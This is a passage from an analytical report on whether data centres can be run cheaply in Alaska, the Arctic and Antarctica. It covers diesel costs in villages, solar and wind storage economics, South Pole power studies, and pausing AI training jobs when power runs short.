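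Some Railbelt power is cheap enough. The *Comparison* gives 6 cents for the Bradley Lake hydroelectric plant and 6.7 cents for a solar farm at Houston, north of Anchorage, but the utilities already sell that electricity to their customers. Governor Dunleavy's figure of 5 cents would also be low enough, if the state gets its pipeline.

The rule covers only energy costs, and a company that cannot get power anywhere else might knowingly break it. An H100 GPU uses about 12,200 kWh a year, including its share of the site's overhead. That costs roughly $820 at the reference price and $2,530 at Alaska's average industrial price. The extra $1,710 a year roughly triples the power bill but is much less than the price of the GPU.

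### The University of Alaska's assessment

Asmus, Holdmann and Gudleifsson (2024), researchers at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, reached a similar view before the current wave of interest. In *Alaska's data center opportunity*, they wrote that a large data centre needs cheap and reliable power, a redundant network connection and skilled local staff. They found that Alaska's commercial electricity rate was much higher than the rate in any of the leading US data centre locations. They called a large data centre in Alaska "a long-term bet" partly because of price, though their biggest worry was the lack of fibre-optic cable to overseas customers.

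They also thought that the cold, the main selling point, might help less than people expect, because cooling is typically "5% or less of ongoing operations and maintenance costs". Comparing this with the break-even rule requires electricity's share of those costs, which they don't give. If electricity were half, eliminating a 5% cooling cost would offset an 11% rise in the power price, the same answer as before. If its share were larger, the permitted rise would be smaller.

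The post is an informed opinion, and its numbers should be treated with caution. The researchers originally estimated that data centres use roughly 20% of the world's electricity, then lowered this to 1–2% in their 2025 update. They kept the 5% figure for cooling but interpreted it more hopefully, writing that for cost-conscious operators "every little bit of savings counts".

Alaska's power prices have risen since then. Each year the Regulatory Commission of Alaska calculates an average household rate for Anchorage, Fairbanks and Juneau. The rate was 19.92 cents for fiscal 2025 and 20.38 cents for fiscal 2026, and the commission's *Notice of Proposed Revision to Power Cost Equalization Base Amount* proposes 22.11 cents. Together the two increases come to 11%, as much as the whole allowance for better cooling.

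### What a village really pays

The regulator calculates that average for Alaska's Power Cost Equalization (PCE) programme, under which the state pays part of the gap between a village's cost of power and the urban average. The subsidy goes to homes and community buildings, so the rate on a household bill is a poor guide to what a data centre would pay.

The Alaska Village Electric Cooperative (AVEC) generates 95% of its power from diesel. Its *What is the "Fuel Cost Charge" on my bill?* (2025) gives the example of a household in Koyuk, on Alaska's west coast, that uses 400 kWh in a month. The charges total about $293, or 73 cents per kilowatt-hour. PCE pays $174 of this, leaving the household to pay 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

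Commercial and industrial customers get no credit. A small business in Koyuk pays 33.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for fuel, which AVEC passes on without a mark-up, and another 34.8 cents for everything else. The non-fuel charge drops to 23.2 cents for use above 750 kWh a month. A data centre would have its own tariff, but at the lower rate its power would cost 56.6 cents per kilowatt-hour including fuel, more than eight times the reference price.

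Retail prices are also a poor guide to the cost of power in Nunavut and Greenland. Each community in Nunavut, a territory in northern Canada, has its own diesel plant and no power line to the south, and the government subsidises household power. Greenland's public utility charges the same basic rate across the country, so customers in Nuuk and other towns with hydropower help pay for settlements that burn diesel. Supplying power to a data centre in one of those settlements would cost the utility far more than the standard rate.

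### Why diesel is dear

A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kWh of heat, and a village generator turns roughly a third of it into electricity, or about 14 kWh. Fuel alone would exceed the 7.5-cent limit if delivered diesel cost more than $1.05 a gallon, and no village in Alaska, Nunavut or Greenland can buy it that cheaply. Even before refining, Alaskan crude oil averaged $78.64 a barrel in July 2026, or $1.87 a gallon.

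Village utilities pay several times the limit. Alaska News' *Global refinery disruptions widened fuel margins in 2026* (2026), which draws on filings with the state regulator, reports that Galena, on the Yukon River, paid $4.97 a gallon for its utility's fuel, up 29% from 2025. That works out at about 36 cents per kilowatt-hour. The island of St. Paul paid about $7.55 a gallon for a shipment of heating fuel, which would come to 54 cents per kilowatt-hour if burned in a generator.

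Part of the reason is the short delivery season. More than 160 communities in western Alaska receive their fuel between May and October, and many buy a year's supply in one or two deliveries, so one month of high prices can set what they pay all winter. War in Iran drove up oil prices in 2026. According to *The Cost of Fuel & Need for Greater PCE Funding* (Stamm, 2026), most of western Alaska's diesel comes from Asian refineries that use Middle Eastern crude. Alaskan crude peaked at $114.66 a barrel in May, as the buying season began. By July it was far cheaper, but suppliers had already bought much of the fuel at spring prices.

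Retail heating fuel can be much more expensive in rural Alaska than the national average. The Alaska Division of Community and Regional Affairs' *Alaska Fuel Price Report* (2026) found an average price of $6.49 a gallon in January in places without a local subsidy, against $3.67 nationally. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *State report shows heating fuel prices are at a record high* (2026) reported that the average had reached a record $7.97 by August. Reuther's *Heating oil costs as much as $12 a gallon* (2026) found still higher prices in some Bering Sea communities in December.

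Fuel that arrives in summer needs tanks to hold it until spring. The Alaska Energy Authority's *Performance Details* puts the cost of a new village tank farm at $10–12 million, and of replacing all such farms at more than $1 billion. Running the tanks also costs money, and the City of St. Paul's *New Home Heating Fuel Prices Announced* (2026) describes a surcharge on every gallon for storage, insurance, maintenance and delivery to the customer.

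Small engines add to the expense. A small diesel generator usually gets less electricity from a gallon than a large one, and even less when it runs well below full power, as it must on a quiet summer night. A village also needs spare generators, because a long winter outage would be dangerous and no neighbouring grid can help. Only a few hundred people share the cost of the engines, tanks, wires and visiting mechanics.

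### Ten megawatts in a village

A 10 MW data centre is small by AI standards, but it would overwhelm any of these systems. Running all year, it would use 87,600 MWh, which would take about 6.3 million gallons of diesel to generate. AVEC burned 9.2 million gallons across its whole network in 2024, and its *2026 Rates* (2026) lists more than 50 communities. Their combined average load works out at around 15 MW, or less than 0.3 MW per community.

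Galena received 433,594 gallons in 2026. The data centre would need 14 times as much, which would cost $31 million a year at Galena's price. The same electricity would cost $5.9 million at the reference price. The data centre would also need to store about 3.1 million gallons for the six months without barges. KNOM's *Western Alaskans brace for lingering high fuel prices* (2026) reports that Crowley Fuels, the region's main supplier, planned to deliver about 37 million gallons that summer. The data centre would use a sixth of that amount.

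Smaller units reduce the problem but don't remove it. Greensparc's 256-GPU unit draws about a third of a megawatt. Running on diesel alone, it would burn about 220,000 gallons a year, half of Galena's annual supply. The unit makes sense only where a village has surplus hydro, wind or other local power. Whether sun and wind could replace diesel altogether depends on how a system gets through the winter.

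### Could a large customer lower everyone's rates?

Supporters of Alaskan data centres argue that a big new customer would help pay for equipment the utility already owns. Rates for other customers fall if the newcomer pays more than the extra cost of serving it. In a 2024 post, Asmus and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which large loads would bring down the Railbelt's costs but won't come until costs are lower.

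Koyuk's figures show how much a diesel village could save by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a small data centre doubled electricity sales and the utility could serve it with its existing engines and staff. The non-fuel cost would fall from 34.8 cents to about 17 cents, and the total price from 68 to 51 cents. The state would keep much of that saving, because its subsidy would shrink as costs fell. But 51 cents is still 7.5 times the reference price, so the data centre would have little reason to come. Even if sales grew further, sharing fixed costs could not bring the price below the cost of fuel, which in Koyuk is five times the reference price.

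The argument works better with hydropower, because using water that would otherwise flow past the turbines costs nothing extra. Greensparc runs a 150-kilowatt data centre on hydropower in Cordova, a fishing town in southern Alaska, and it has helped to lower rates there, according to slides for the Alaska Legislature's *HB 259*. In their 2025 update, Asmus and colleagues point to Iceland, where aluminium smelters and later data centres gave the power companies large, steady customers. Iceland could meet their demand with hydroelectric and geothermal plants, which cost a lot to build but little to run, whereas the Railbelt would have to meet similar demand mostly with fuel.

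Imported LNG would cost 36–71% more than Cook Inlet gas. If the utility averaged its fuel costs across all customers, LNG imported only because of the data centre would raise household bills.

The other danger is stranded equipment. A utility might borrow for generators and tanks that last decades, and if the data centre closed or moved after five years, the remaining customers would have to repay the loans. Chugach Electric holds that a large new customer should cover its full cost of service. The Alaska Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 250* (2026), introduced in February, would prevent other customers' rates from including costs that a utility incurs only because of a data centre. HB 259 would use take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for an agreed amount of power whether or not it uses it. Neither approach gives much protection if the data centre company goes bankrupt, so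 a careful utility would also want a deposit or advance payment for the equipment.

### Fuel for the South Pole

The Amundsen-Scott South Pole Station has the longest fuel supply line of any site considered here. According to Hackaday's summary of an IT engineer's blog, a tanker ship brings the fuel to McMurdo Station on the Antarctic coast, and planes or tractors take it on to the Pole. The plane, an LC-130 fitted with skis, burns 1.33 kg of fuel for each kilogram it delivers. The tractor journey, 1,600 km over compacted snow and ice, takes about 40 days and burns 0.56 kg for each kilogram delivered.

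Each gallon used at the Pole therefore requires 1.56 gallons at McMurdo if delivered by tractor, or 2.33 if delivered by air. If fuel at McMurdo cost what Galena paid, the fuel for each kilowatt-hour at the Pole would cost 55 cents by tractor or 83 cents by air, excluding the cost of vehicles and crews.

The station has three diesel generators, each limited to 750 kilowatts by the thin air and the special cold-weather fuel. One of Nvidia's largest racks draws 330 kilowatts, nearly half of one generator's output. A 10 MW data centre would need more than four times the output of all three generators, and the tractors supplying it would burn 3.5 million gallons of fuel a year.

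### Emissions

The break-even rule also works for carbon dioxide if you replace the price with emissions per kilowatt-hour. A lower PUE can make up for slightly dirtier power, but not for the differences between these grids, which are far too large.

According to Arctida, electricity in Finland, Iceland and the northern parts of Sweden and Norway causes 4 to 13 times less carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than electricity in California. Greenland, which has both hydropower and diesel, is in the middle. Arctida expects data centres in Alaska and Nunavut to cause more emissions than those in Russia, where gas is the most common fuel. Within Alaska, a unit on Cordova's hydropower would cause much lower emissions than one in Koyuk.

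Burning a gallon of diesel releases about 10.2 kg of carbon dioxide, or 0.73 kg for each kilowatt-hour from a village generator. An efficient gas plant releases roughly 0.38 kg per kilowatt-hour. A site in a diesel-powered village with a PUE of 1.071 would therefore emit about 70% more for the same computing than a gas-powered site in a hot climate with a PUE of 1.191. At the South Pole, diesel power releases 1.1 kg per kilowatt-hour if the fuel comes by tractor and 1.7 kg if it comes by air, not counting emissions from the ship to McMurdo.

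Grid averages can understate the emissions caused by a new data centre in the Nordic countries. A site in Narvik uses hydropower that might otherwise have gone south and replaced some fossil generation there. But when the power lines out of the region are full, the surplus cannot be exported, and using it in Narvik adds almost no emissions.

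## Can solar power carry a data centre through a polar year?

Solar power alone cannot run a data centre through a polar winter at a reasonable cost. To get through 120 dark days, a 100 MW site would need batteries costing about 20 times as much as its chips. Adding wind cuts the storage needed from months to days. In the most remote places, a mix of wind, solar, batteries and a little diesel is far cheaper than diesel alone. But at the South Pole, the best-studied case, power from this mix would still cost about 12 times what a large factory pays for electricity in the United States.

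### How much sunlight reaches the poles

The amount of sunlight arriving above the atmosphere depends on latitude and date. Rose, in *Distribution of insolation*, derives the standard formula for the daily average on a level surface:

Q = (S₀ ÷ π) × (d̄ ÷ d)² × (h₀ sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ sin h₀)

Q is a 24-hour average in watts per square metre. S₀, about 1,361 watts per square metre, is the strength of sunlight on a surface facing the sun at the Earth's average distance, and (d̄ ÷ d)² corrects for the actual distance that day. φ is the site's latitude. δ is the latitude where the sun stands overhead at noon, which moves between 23.4° N in June and 23.4° S in December. h₀ is the angle, in radians, through which the Earth turns between noon and sunset, given by cos h₀ = −tan φ tan δ.

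A low sun spreads the same beam over more ground, so the sunlight's strength at any moment is S₀ times the sine of the sun's angle above the horizon. The formula adds this up from sunrise to sunset and divides by the length of the whole day. h₀ is π on days when the sun never sets and zero on days when it never rises, which makes Q zero too.

At a pole in midsummer, the sun circles at a height of 23.4°, so level ground receives 40% of the full beam for 24 hours a day. At the equator on an equinox, the sun passes directly overhead but is up for only half the day, so the 24-hour average is 32%. *Orbital variations, insolation, and the ice ages* gives the midsummer peak as 525 watts per square metre at the North Pole and 562 at the South Pole, where summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun. The equator never gets more than about 440. According to a teaching exercise by UCAR, an American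 atmospheric research consortium, a polar site receives more sunlight per day than the equator does on its best day for more than two months of the year.

Despite this lead, a pole receives less sunlight than the equator over the whole year because it is dark for half of it. The pole's annual average is about 172 watts per square metre, which is 41% of the equator's average of about 416.

The table applies the formula to five places around the 21st of each month. It gives solar energy in kilowatt-hours per square metre of level ground per day, before any loss in the atmosphere, with the hours of daylight in brackets. Utqiagvik is the northernmost town in Alaska, and Longyearbyen is the main town on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago.

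| Month | Phoenix, Arizona (33° N) | Narvik (68° N) | Utqiagvik (71° N) | Longyearbyen (78° N) | South Pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5.5 (10) | 0.1 (4) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 11.6 (24) |
| February | 6.9 (11) | 1.3 (8) | 0.8 (8) | 0.0 (3) | 6.6 (24) |
| March | 8.7 (12) | 3.9 (12) | 3.4 (12) | 2.1 (13) | 0.0 (24) |
| April | 10.3 (13) | 7.2 (16) | 6.9 (17) | 6.3 (24) | 0 (0) |
| May | 11.2 (14) | 10.3 (22) | 10.4 (24) | 10.8 (24) | 0 (0) |
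| June | 11.5 (14) | 11.7 (24) | 11.9 (24) | 12.3 (24) | 0 (0) |
| July | 11.1 (14) | 10.2 (22) | 10.3 (24) | 10.7 (24) | 0 (0) |
| August | 10.1 (13) | 7.1 (16) | 6.8 (17) | 6.2 (24) | 0 (0) |
| September | 8.6 (12) | 3.8 (12) | 3.3 (12) | 2.1 (13) | 0.0 (24) |
| October | 6.9 (11) | 1.2 (8) | 0.8 (8) | 0.0 (3) | 6.6 (24) |
| November | 5.4 (10) | 0.1 (4) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 11.5 (24) |
| December | 4.9 (10) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 13.4 (24) |
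| Whole year | 3,100 | 1,760 | 1,700 | 1,580 | 1,510 |

At the equinoxes, the sun stays on the South Pole's horizon all day and provides almost no energy. In Phoenix, the sunniest month brings only 2.4 times as much sunlight as the least sunny, so a solar farm there can be sized for December without wasting most of its summer output. In Utqiagvik, no solar array could be large enough to meet demand in December because the town gets no direct sunlight that month.

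### Electricity from a low sun

Polar sunlight also passes through more air, which weakens it. When the sun is 23.4° above the horizon, its light crosses about 2.5 times as much atmosphere as it does from overhead. Upright panels can make up for some of the loss. A level panel at the South Pole catches at most 40% of the midsummer beam, while a vertical panel facing the sun catches 92%. The sun circles the whole horizon, so the array designed in *Feasibility of renewable energy for power generation at the South Pole* (Babinec, Baring-Gould and colleagues, 2023) has vertical panels facing four ways. Upright panels also collect less snow.

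Bifacial solar panels generate electricity from light that strikes the back as well as the front. They suit snowy places because snow reflects light well. At the South Pole, it reflects 83–97% of incoming light, according to Babinec and colleagues.

*Field Performance of South-Facing and East-West Facing Bifacial Modules in the Arctic* (Pike, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) reports a 13-month test of six solar panels in Fairbanks, at 64° N. Two ordinary and two bifacial (two-sided) panels were tilted towards the south, and two more bifacial panels stood vertically, facing east and west. The tilted bifacial panels produced 21% more than the ordinary ones. The vertical pair produced almost exactly as much as the tilted bifacial pair, and spread its output more evenly over the day. In Central Europe, by contrast, a one-sided panel on a south-facing wall produces only 60–70% as much as a well-tilted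 one, according to *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026).

The 21% is probably too high for a large solar farm, where rows of panels shade the snow behind them. Pike and colleagues also left snow-covered periods out of their comparisons. One omitted period, from mid-November to mid-January, covered 15% of the year but typically brings only 2% of the year's sunlight.

Cold also raises the output of solar panels, by about 0.5% for each degree of cooling according to Stein (2018) in *Solar PV Performance and New Technologies in Northern Latitude Regions*. Manufacturers rate panels at a cell temperature of 25 °C, so a panel at 0 °C would produce 12.5% more than its rating and a desert panel at 60 °C would produce 17.5% less. For the same light, the cold panel would make about a third more electricity than the desert panel.

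Motorised mounts that follow the sun can add even more. Three such arrays in Alaska gained 48–86%, according to work by Tonita and colleagues cited in *Review on State-of-the-art Energy Systems in the Arctic* (Babar and Sartori, 2026). Only one tracking system had failed after 12 years, and panels wore out more slowly in cold and polar climates than in warmer ones. Operators typically lock the mounts from October to March, when there is little sun to follow.

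All these improvements, including the 21% gain from a panel's back side and the 12% gain from the cold, raise output only in months that already have sun, so panels still produce nothing in December.

Babar and Sartori write that an Arctic system may need three to four times as many panels as a comparable southern one to produce the same annual output. That estimate looks too high for northern Alaska. The Belfer Center's *Solar Energy in the Arctic*, a 2025 study by Henry Lee and Windy Dewi, puts the output of a 1.35 MW solar farm in Kotzebue, just north of the Arctic Circle, at 1,108 MWh a year. That is 821 kWh per kilowatt of panels, a capacity factor of 9.4%. The Central European benchmark in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* is 1,150 kWh per kilowatt, so Kotzebue would need about 1.4 times as many panels as a Central European site, and perhaps twice as many as a desert site. Panels are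 now cheap enough that a developer might accept the extra panels.

### Storing the summer

In Lee and Dewi's modelling, the panels in northwest Alaska produce almost no electricity from November through February. Over those 120 days, a 100 MW load uses 100 MW × 24 hours × 120 days = 288,000 MWh, or 288 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

The Belfer Center study puts the price of batteries that store four or five hours of power at just under $200 per kWh in 2025. At $200, 288 GWh of batteries would cost $57.6 billion. The site would hold about 72,000 H100 GPUs, based on Patel and colleagues' figure for the power each one needs. If each GPU cost $40,000 with its share of the servers and network, the computing equipment would cost $2.9 billion, a twentieth of the price of the batteries. Battery prices would have to fall to $10 per kWh for the batteries to cost the same as the computing equipment.

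Storing summer solar power for winter would be expensive because the battery would charge and discharge only once a year. A battery that costs $200 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and cycles daily for 20 years delivers its full capacity 7,300 times, which adds about 3 cents to each kilowatt-hour delivered. A seasonal battery would do so only 20 times over the same period, adding $10 per kilowatt-hour, roughly 150 times what a large factory pays for power.

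Diesel is expensive, but it stores energy for winter much more cheaply than a battery does. Generating 288 GWh would take about 21 million gallons, or about $100 million of fuel at the price Galena paid in 2026. The battery would cost as much as 560 winters of diesel.

Even in a sunny place, the cost of an off-grid solar system depends more on the least sunny five days than on the average sunlight over the year. In Utqiagvik, the worst spell lasts more than two months. Instead of building a system to cover that period, an operator could turn the computers off for the winter, but would lose a third of the year's computing.

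A site can store surplus electricity as hydrogen. An electrolyser uses the electricity to split water, tanks hold the hydrogen, and a fuel cell turns it back into electricity when needed. Storing more energy adds only the cost of more tanks, but each conversion loses energy. Babar and Sartori cite a study in which hydrogen storage returned 26.7% of the electricity put into it, compared with 81% for batteries. With hydrogen storage at 26.7%, the site would have to put in about 1,080 GWh each summer to get 288 GWh back. That input is more than the 876 GWh the site uses in a whole year.

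Because of the losses, a site with hydrogen would need about 2 gigawatts of panels at Kotzebue's yield, compared with about 1.15 gigawatts for a site with batteries. At the $2.31 per watt that Lee and Dewi assume for a solar farm in northwest Alaska, the extra panels would cost about $2 billion. That is a small fraction of the battery's price, so hydrogen would be the cheaper option if the tanks and machinery were cheap enough.

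The site would need to store some 17,000 tonnes of hydrogen, since a kilogram contains about 33 kWh and a fuel cell might recover half of that. Babar and Sartori report that McKinley and colleagues judged seasonal hydrogen storage impractical for a remote power system that would have needed at most 120 tonnes. They also cite a study in which Temiz and Dincer designed an 11.2 MW Arctic data centre that runs entirely on solar power and hydrogen. The design exists only as a model, which shows that the energy can balance over a year but not that the system would be affordable.

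Other long-duration batteries, many of them water-based, are under development. The US Department of Energy wants long-duration storage to cost 90% less than lithium-ion batteries. If that brought the price down to $20 per kWh, the 288 GWh would cost $5.8 billion, still twice as much as the chips. Many of these batteries also return only 45–60% of the energy put into them, according to Babinec and colleagues, and the water-based ones can freeze.

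### Wind in the dark months

Wind complements polar sunlight well because it is strongest from September to April in much of the Arctic. Babar and Sartori add that denser cold air pushes harder on turbine blades, which can raise output by about 5% in winter.

Cold also causes problems for wind turbines. Ice changes the shape of the blades and can reduce a turbine's performance by 17–30%. Metals become brittle, and at about −40 °C some turbines have to shut down. Babar and Sartori expect Arctic wind projects to cost two to three times as much as similar projects in temperate regions. If wind power cost 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in a temperate region, it would cost 8–12 cents in the Arctic, excluding any backup, which is above the 7.5 cents that a very efficient cold site can afford.

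Backup is still necessary because the wind can drop for days. According to Babar and Sartori, no Arctic facility has yet run through a winter without a diesel engine. They evidently mean isolated power systems, since towns like Narvik run on a hydropower grid. A Russian facility is intended to be the first to run through the winter without diesel, using wind, solar, lithium-ion batteries and hydrogen.

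The last few per cent of diesel are the hardest to replace. McKinley and colleagues found that a remote system could save money by getting half its power from renewables, and could get three-quarters at a competitive cost, but that 90% or more was uneconomic. In an earlier study of an Arctic site, Chade and colleagues found that a mix of wind, hydrogen and diesel could cut diesel use by 85% and pay for itself in under four years, but that removing diesel altogether made the system too expensive.

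### The South Pole study

Babinec and colleagues, at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory and National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), produced the most detailed published plan for polar renewable power. They studied how to supply a constant 170 kW to a future experiment at the South Pole. One of Nvidia's largest racks draws about twice that much power.

The study used hourly weather for one year, combining sunlight data from 2016 with wind data from 2003. An NREL program searched for the mix of equipment with the lowest cost over 15 years. The study assumed that diesel costs $40 a gallon delivered to the Pole, rises in price by 2.7% a year, and yields 12 kWh a gallon. Delivering equipment costs $19.80 per kilogram, so a wind turbine costs more to ship than to buy and install.

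The last column divides each system's lifetime cost by its energy output, with both discounted at the study's rate of 3%.

| System | Solar (kW) | Wind (kW) | Battery (kWh) | Diesel (gallons a year) | Upfront cost | 15-year cost | Cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel only | – | – | – | 124,000 | – | $72.8m | $4.09 |
| Diesel and solar | 680 | – | 110 | 73,700 | $3.8m | $47.5m | $2.67 |
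| Diesel and wind | – | 780 | 3,310 | 9,500 | $10.7m | $18.9m | $1.06 |
| Diesel, solar and wind | 180 | 570 | 3,410 | 5,600 | $9.7m | $14.9m | $0.84 |
| Solar and wind, no diesel | 120 | 600 | 12,570 | 0 | $17.4m | $19.4m | $1.09 |
| Diesel, solar, wind and long-duration battery | 200 | 580 | 2,210 | 8,500 | $8.9m | $15.9m | $0.89 |

The cheapest system combines solar panels, wind turbines and diesel generators with a lithium-ion battery. It replaces about 95% of the diesel, saves nearly $58 million over 15 years and pays for itself in 2.1 years. Most of the fuel savings come from wind. Without turbines, even 680 kW of panels, four times the load, saves only 41% of the fuel.

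A much smaller array can provide most of the solar saving. When the researchers sized the array only for the brightest months, November to January, 350 kW of panels saved 36% of the fuel. The other 330 kW in the larger array mainly served the weeks near sunrise and sunset.

Going from 95% to 100% renewable power nearly quadruples the battery capacity needed, to about three days of supply, and raises the lifetime cost by 30%. Solar alone would need 120 days of storage, so adding wind would cut the storage to about a fortieth, if the wind behaves as it did in 2003. A longer calm in another year would require more storage. For a 100 MW load, the diesel-free system would need about 7.4 GWh of batteries, which would cost $1.5 billion at $200 per kWh, about half as much as the chips.

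The results are not very sensitive to the price of fuel. With diesel at $30 a gallon and more efficient generators, the savings fall to $31.8 million and the payback time rises to 2.8 years. Based on the table, the diesel-free system would break even with diesel at about $11 a gallon.

The assumption that the turbines can run in polar cold is more doubtful. The turbine the researchers chose shuts down below −40 °C, and the average temperature at the Pole is about −50 °C. They assumed that engineers could adapt it to run down to −70 °C. Ian Baring-Gould, one of the researchers, told NREL's news service that they are "fairly confident" of this (Hicks, *How To Power the South Pole With Renewable Energy Technologies*, 2024), but nobody has run turbines of this size there at such temperatures. If the limit stayed at −40 °C, the turbines would stand still for much of the winter, when the station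 needs them most.

The foundations are also unproven. The towers would stand on the Pole's thick ice sheet, and so far only small turbines have been built on ice. Baring-Gould saw no obstacle in principle, but said success was "not a slam dunk".

### Why cheap compared with diesel is not cheap

The savings are so large because diesel power at the Pole costs $4.09 per kilowatt-hour for fuel alone. The best system still costs 84 cents, about 12 times the 6.77 cents that a large American factory pays, and the diesel-free one costs 16 times the factory price. The study lists solar power at 23 cents and wind at 33 cents, but these figures cover only the panels and turbines, not the batteries and fuel that keep the supply steady or the surplus power that goes to waste.

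The station's experiments have to be at the Pole because the cold, dry air lets telescopes detect faint microwaves from the early universe. For them, the right comparison is between solar power and diesel. A training cluster can go elsewhere, so its owner would compare the Pole with a site such as Texas.

A 170 MW data centre would draw a thousand times as much power as the experiment. Multiplying the cheapest system by a thousand gives 5,700 turbines of 100 kW each, 180 MW of panels and 3.4 GWh of batteries. Based on the study's equipment weights, this would weigh about 220,000 tonnes and cost $4.4 billion to ship at $19.80 per kilogram. Flying it in 10 tonnes at a time would take 22,000 flights.

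The researchers chose 100 kW turbines because they fit inside a C-130 transport plane and need little equipment to erect. Larger turbines would reduce the number of towers and usually the cost per kilowatt, but a developer who wanted multi-megawatt machines would first have to build a way to deliver and lift them.

The study counts only fuel as the cost of diesel power because the station already owns its generators. A new 170 MW site would also have to buy enough generators to carry its whole load through a calm spell, and store fuel for them. It would burn 5.6 million gallons of diesel a year, 45 times what the 170 kW experiment would use if it ran on diesel alone.

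On paper, a thousandfold system would save $58 billion compared with diesel, but that saving would also be fictional because nobody would build a 170 MW diesel data centre at the South Pole. Even with the cheapest energy mix, the data centre's power bill would average about $1.2 billion a year, compared with about $100 million at the factory price.

### Solar power in northwest Alaska

In a study from Harvard University's Belfer Center, Lee and Dewi looked at a less extreme case. They compared solar power with diesel in six communities in northwest Alaska that have no road or power line to the rest of the state. These villages need their generators for the winter even if they install solar panels, so the panels save only fuel. The table compares the cost of diesel fuel per kilowatt-hour in August 2023 with the study's central estimate of the cost of solar power, without subsidies or batteries.

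| Community | Diesel fuel (cents per kWh) | Solar power (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Kivalina | 42.6 | 52.2 |
| Deering | 48.6 | 48.7 |
| Selawik | 55.7 | 46.0 |
| Kotzebue | 61.7 | 48.7 |
| Kobuk | 114.5 | 52.6 |
| Ambler | 144.9 | 52.6 |

Solar power was clearly cheaper in four of the six communities. Fuel prices explain the difference, since solar costs vary little from place to place. Ambler, far up a river, paid $18.34 a gallon for fuel, while Kivalina, on the coast, paid $6.15. At 2021 fuel prices, solar would not have been cheaper in Kotzebue either.

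The study may overstate the cost of solar power. Lee and Dewi list an installed price of $2.31 per watt, upkeep of $75 per kilowatt a year, a discount rate of 5.8% and a life of 25 years. With these inputs, the usual formula gives about 31 cents per kilowatt-hour in Kotzebue, so the published 48.7 cents seems to include costs they did not list. Even 31 cents is more than four times the factory price.

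The outputs come from an NREL calculator that uses typical weather, and a real month can differ from its estimate by 30%. In the calculator, northwest Alaska gets its strongest sunlight in April because June and July are cloudier. Kotzebue would need nearly three such solar farms to generate as much electricity in a year as one of Greensparc's 256-GPU units uses, but they would produce almost nothing between November and February.

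### Stations that already use wind and sun

China's Qinling station opened on the Ross Sea coast of Antarctica in 2024. Its wind and solar power system has 100 kW of turbines, 130 kW of panels, a 30 kW hydrogen fuel cell and a 300 kWh battery, according to Tsinghua University, where some of the designers worked. Scientific American's *How China Brought Clean Energy to Antarctica's Frigid Darkness* reports that the system cost $14 million to develop. The designers tested equipment at −50 °C in a laboratory with artificial blizzards. They chose lithium-titanate batteries, which work better in the cold than common types, and put them in a heated case. Some of the wind turbines are shaped like upturned eggbeaters, which lowers their centre of gravity and exposes less blade to the gales.

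In January 2026, after the station's first full winter with the system, CGTN's *Qinling Station showcases China's green polar technologies* (2026) reported that wind, solar and hydrogen supplied more than 60% of its electricity. In August, the station's head, Wang Tao, said in People's Daily Online's *China's newest Antarctic station achieves green energy breakthrough* (2026) that renewables exceed 60% in summer and reach about 50% in the polar night "when wind conditions are favorable". The winter average is presumably below 50%, and diesel generators cover the rest.

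Wang also said that the station would burn at least 200 tons more diesel a year without the system. At a village generator's efficiency, that much fuel would produce almost 900 MWh, an average of about 100 kW. That is surprisingly high for 100 kW of turbines and 130 kW of panels, so the estimate may include heating fuel or be based on inefficient generators. Neither report gives metered output in kilowatt-hours, which would show how much electricity the system generates.

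Qinling's hydrogen store can cover only a small part of a polar winter. China Daily reports that it can supply 30 kW for 14 days, about 10 MWh. The station's maximum load is 150 kW, which the whole system can supply for two and a half hours without wind or sun. A 100 MW data centre would need more than 28,000 of these hydrogen stores to get through 120 dark days.

Other Antarctic stations rely on renewable power to very different degrees. Babinec and colleagues report that 30 kW of solar panels at Australia's Casey Station supply about 10% of its annual energy. Three wind turbines totalling 990 kW supply tens of per cent of the energy used by New Zealand's Scott Base and the American McMurdo Station. Belgium's Princess Elisabeth Station runs entirely on wind and sun, but its staff live there only in summer.

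## Can the computing stop when the power does?

AI jobs can stop when power runs short and resume later, but leaving new chips idle for months almost always costs more than buying expensive power. An Nvidia H100 rents for about $2.40 to $2.80 an hour. The electricity to run it for that hour costs about 9 cents at US industrial rates and about 74 cents in the diesel-powered village of Koyuk. A site that ran only in the polar summer would therefore need very cheap chips as well as cheap power.

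### Saving a job's state

A checkpoint is a copy of everything a job needs to resume. For a training run, that means the model's weights (the numbers it learns), the training algorithm's record of how each weight has been changing, and the job's place in the data.

*Green Distributed AI Training* (2025) gives checkpoint sizes of about 1 GB for small, older models, 10–300 GB for medium to large language models, and more than 10 terabytes for the largest training runs. Adding GPUs doesn't necessarily make the checkpoint bigger, because groups of GPUs often train identical copies of the model on different data, and the operator saves only one copy. Inference needs much less storage space. A half-written answer takes up 10–100 kilobytes if the system keeps only the text, or 1–10 GB if it also keeps the model's working memory of that text.

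The main loss from a pause is time, because the GPUs do no useful work while they save the checkpoint, reload it and restart the flow of data. If this takes 30 minutes, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs loses 8,000 GPU-hours, worth roughly $20,000 at recent rental prices. A sudden power cut also destroys all work since the last checkpoint, an average of another 30 minutes if the cluster saves every hour. With a few minutes' warning, the operator can save a checkpoint just before the cluster stops.

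Short stretches of cheap power are therefore hard to use. *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (2026) describes a prototype that trains only when a grid has surplus renewable power. It uses one site if only one has a surplus, combines several if it can, and pauses if none does. According to the paper, restarting can take up most of the gain when the surpluses are short or sporadic. For jobs that move between sites, *Green Distributed AI Training* limits the combined time for transfer, loading and downtime to less than 10% of the period of surplus power. Under that rule, a 30-minute interruption is acceptable only if at least five hours of power follow it.

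### Field trials of flexible computing

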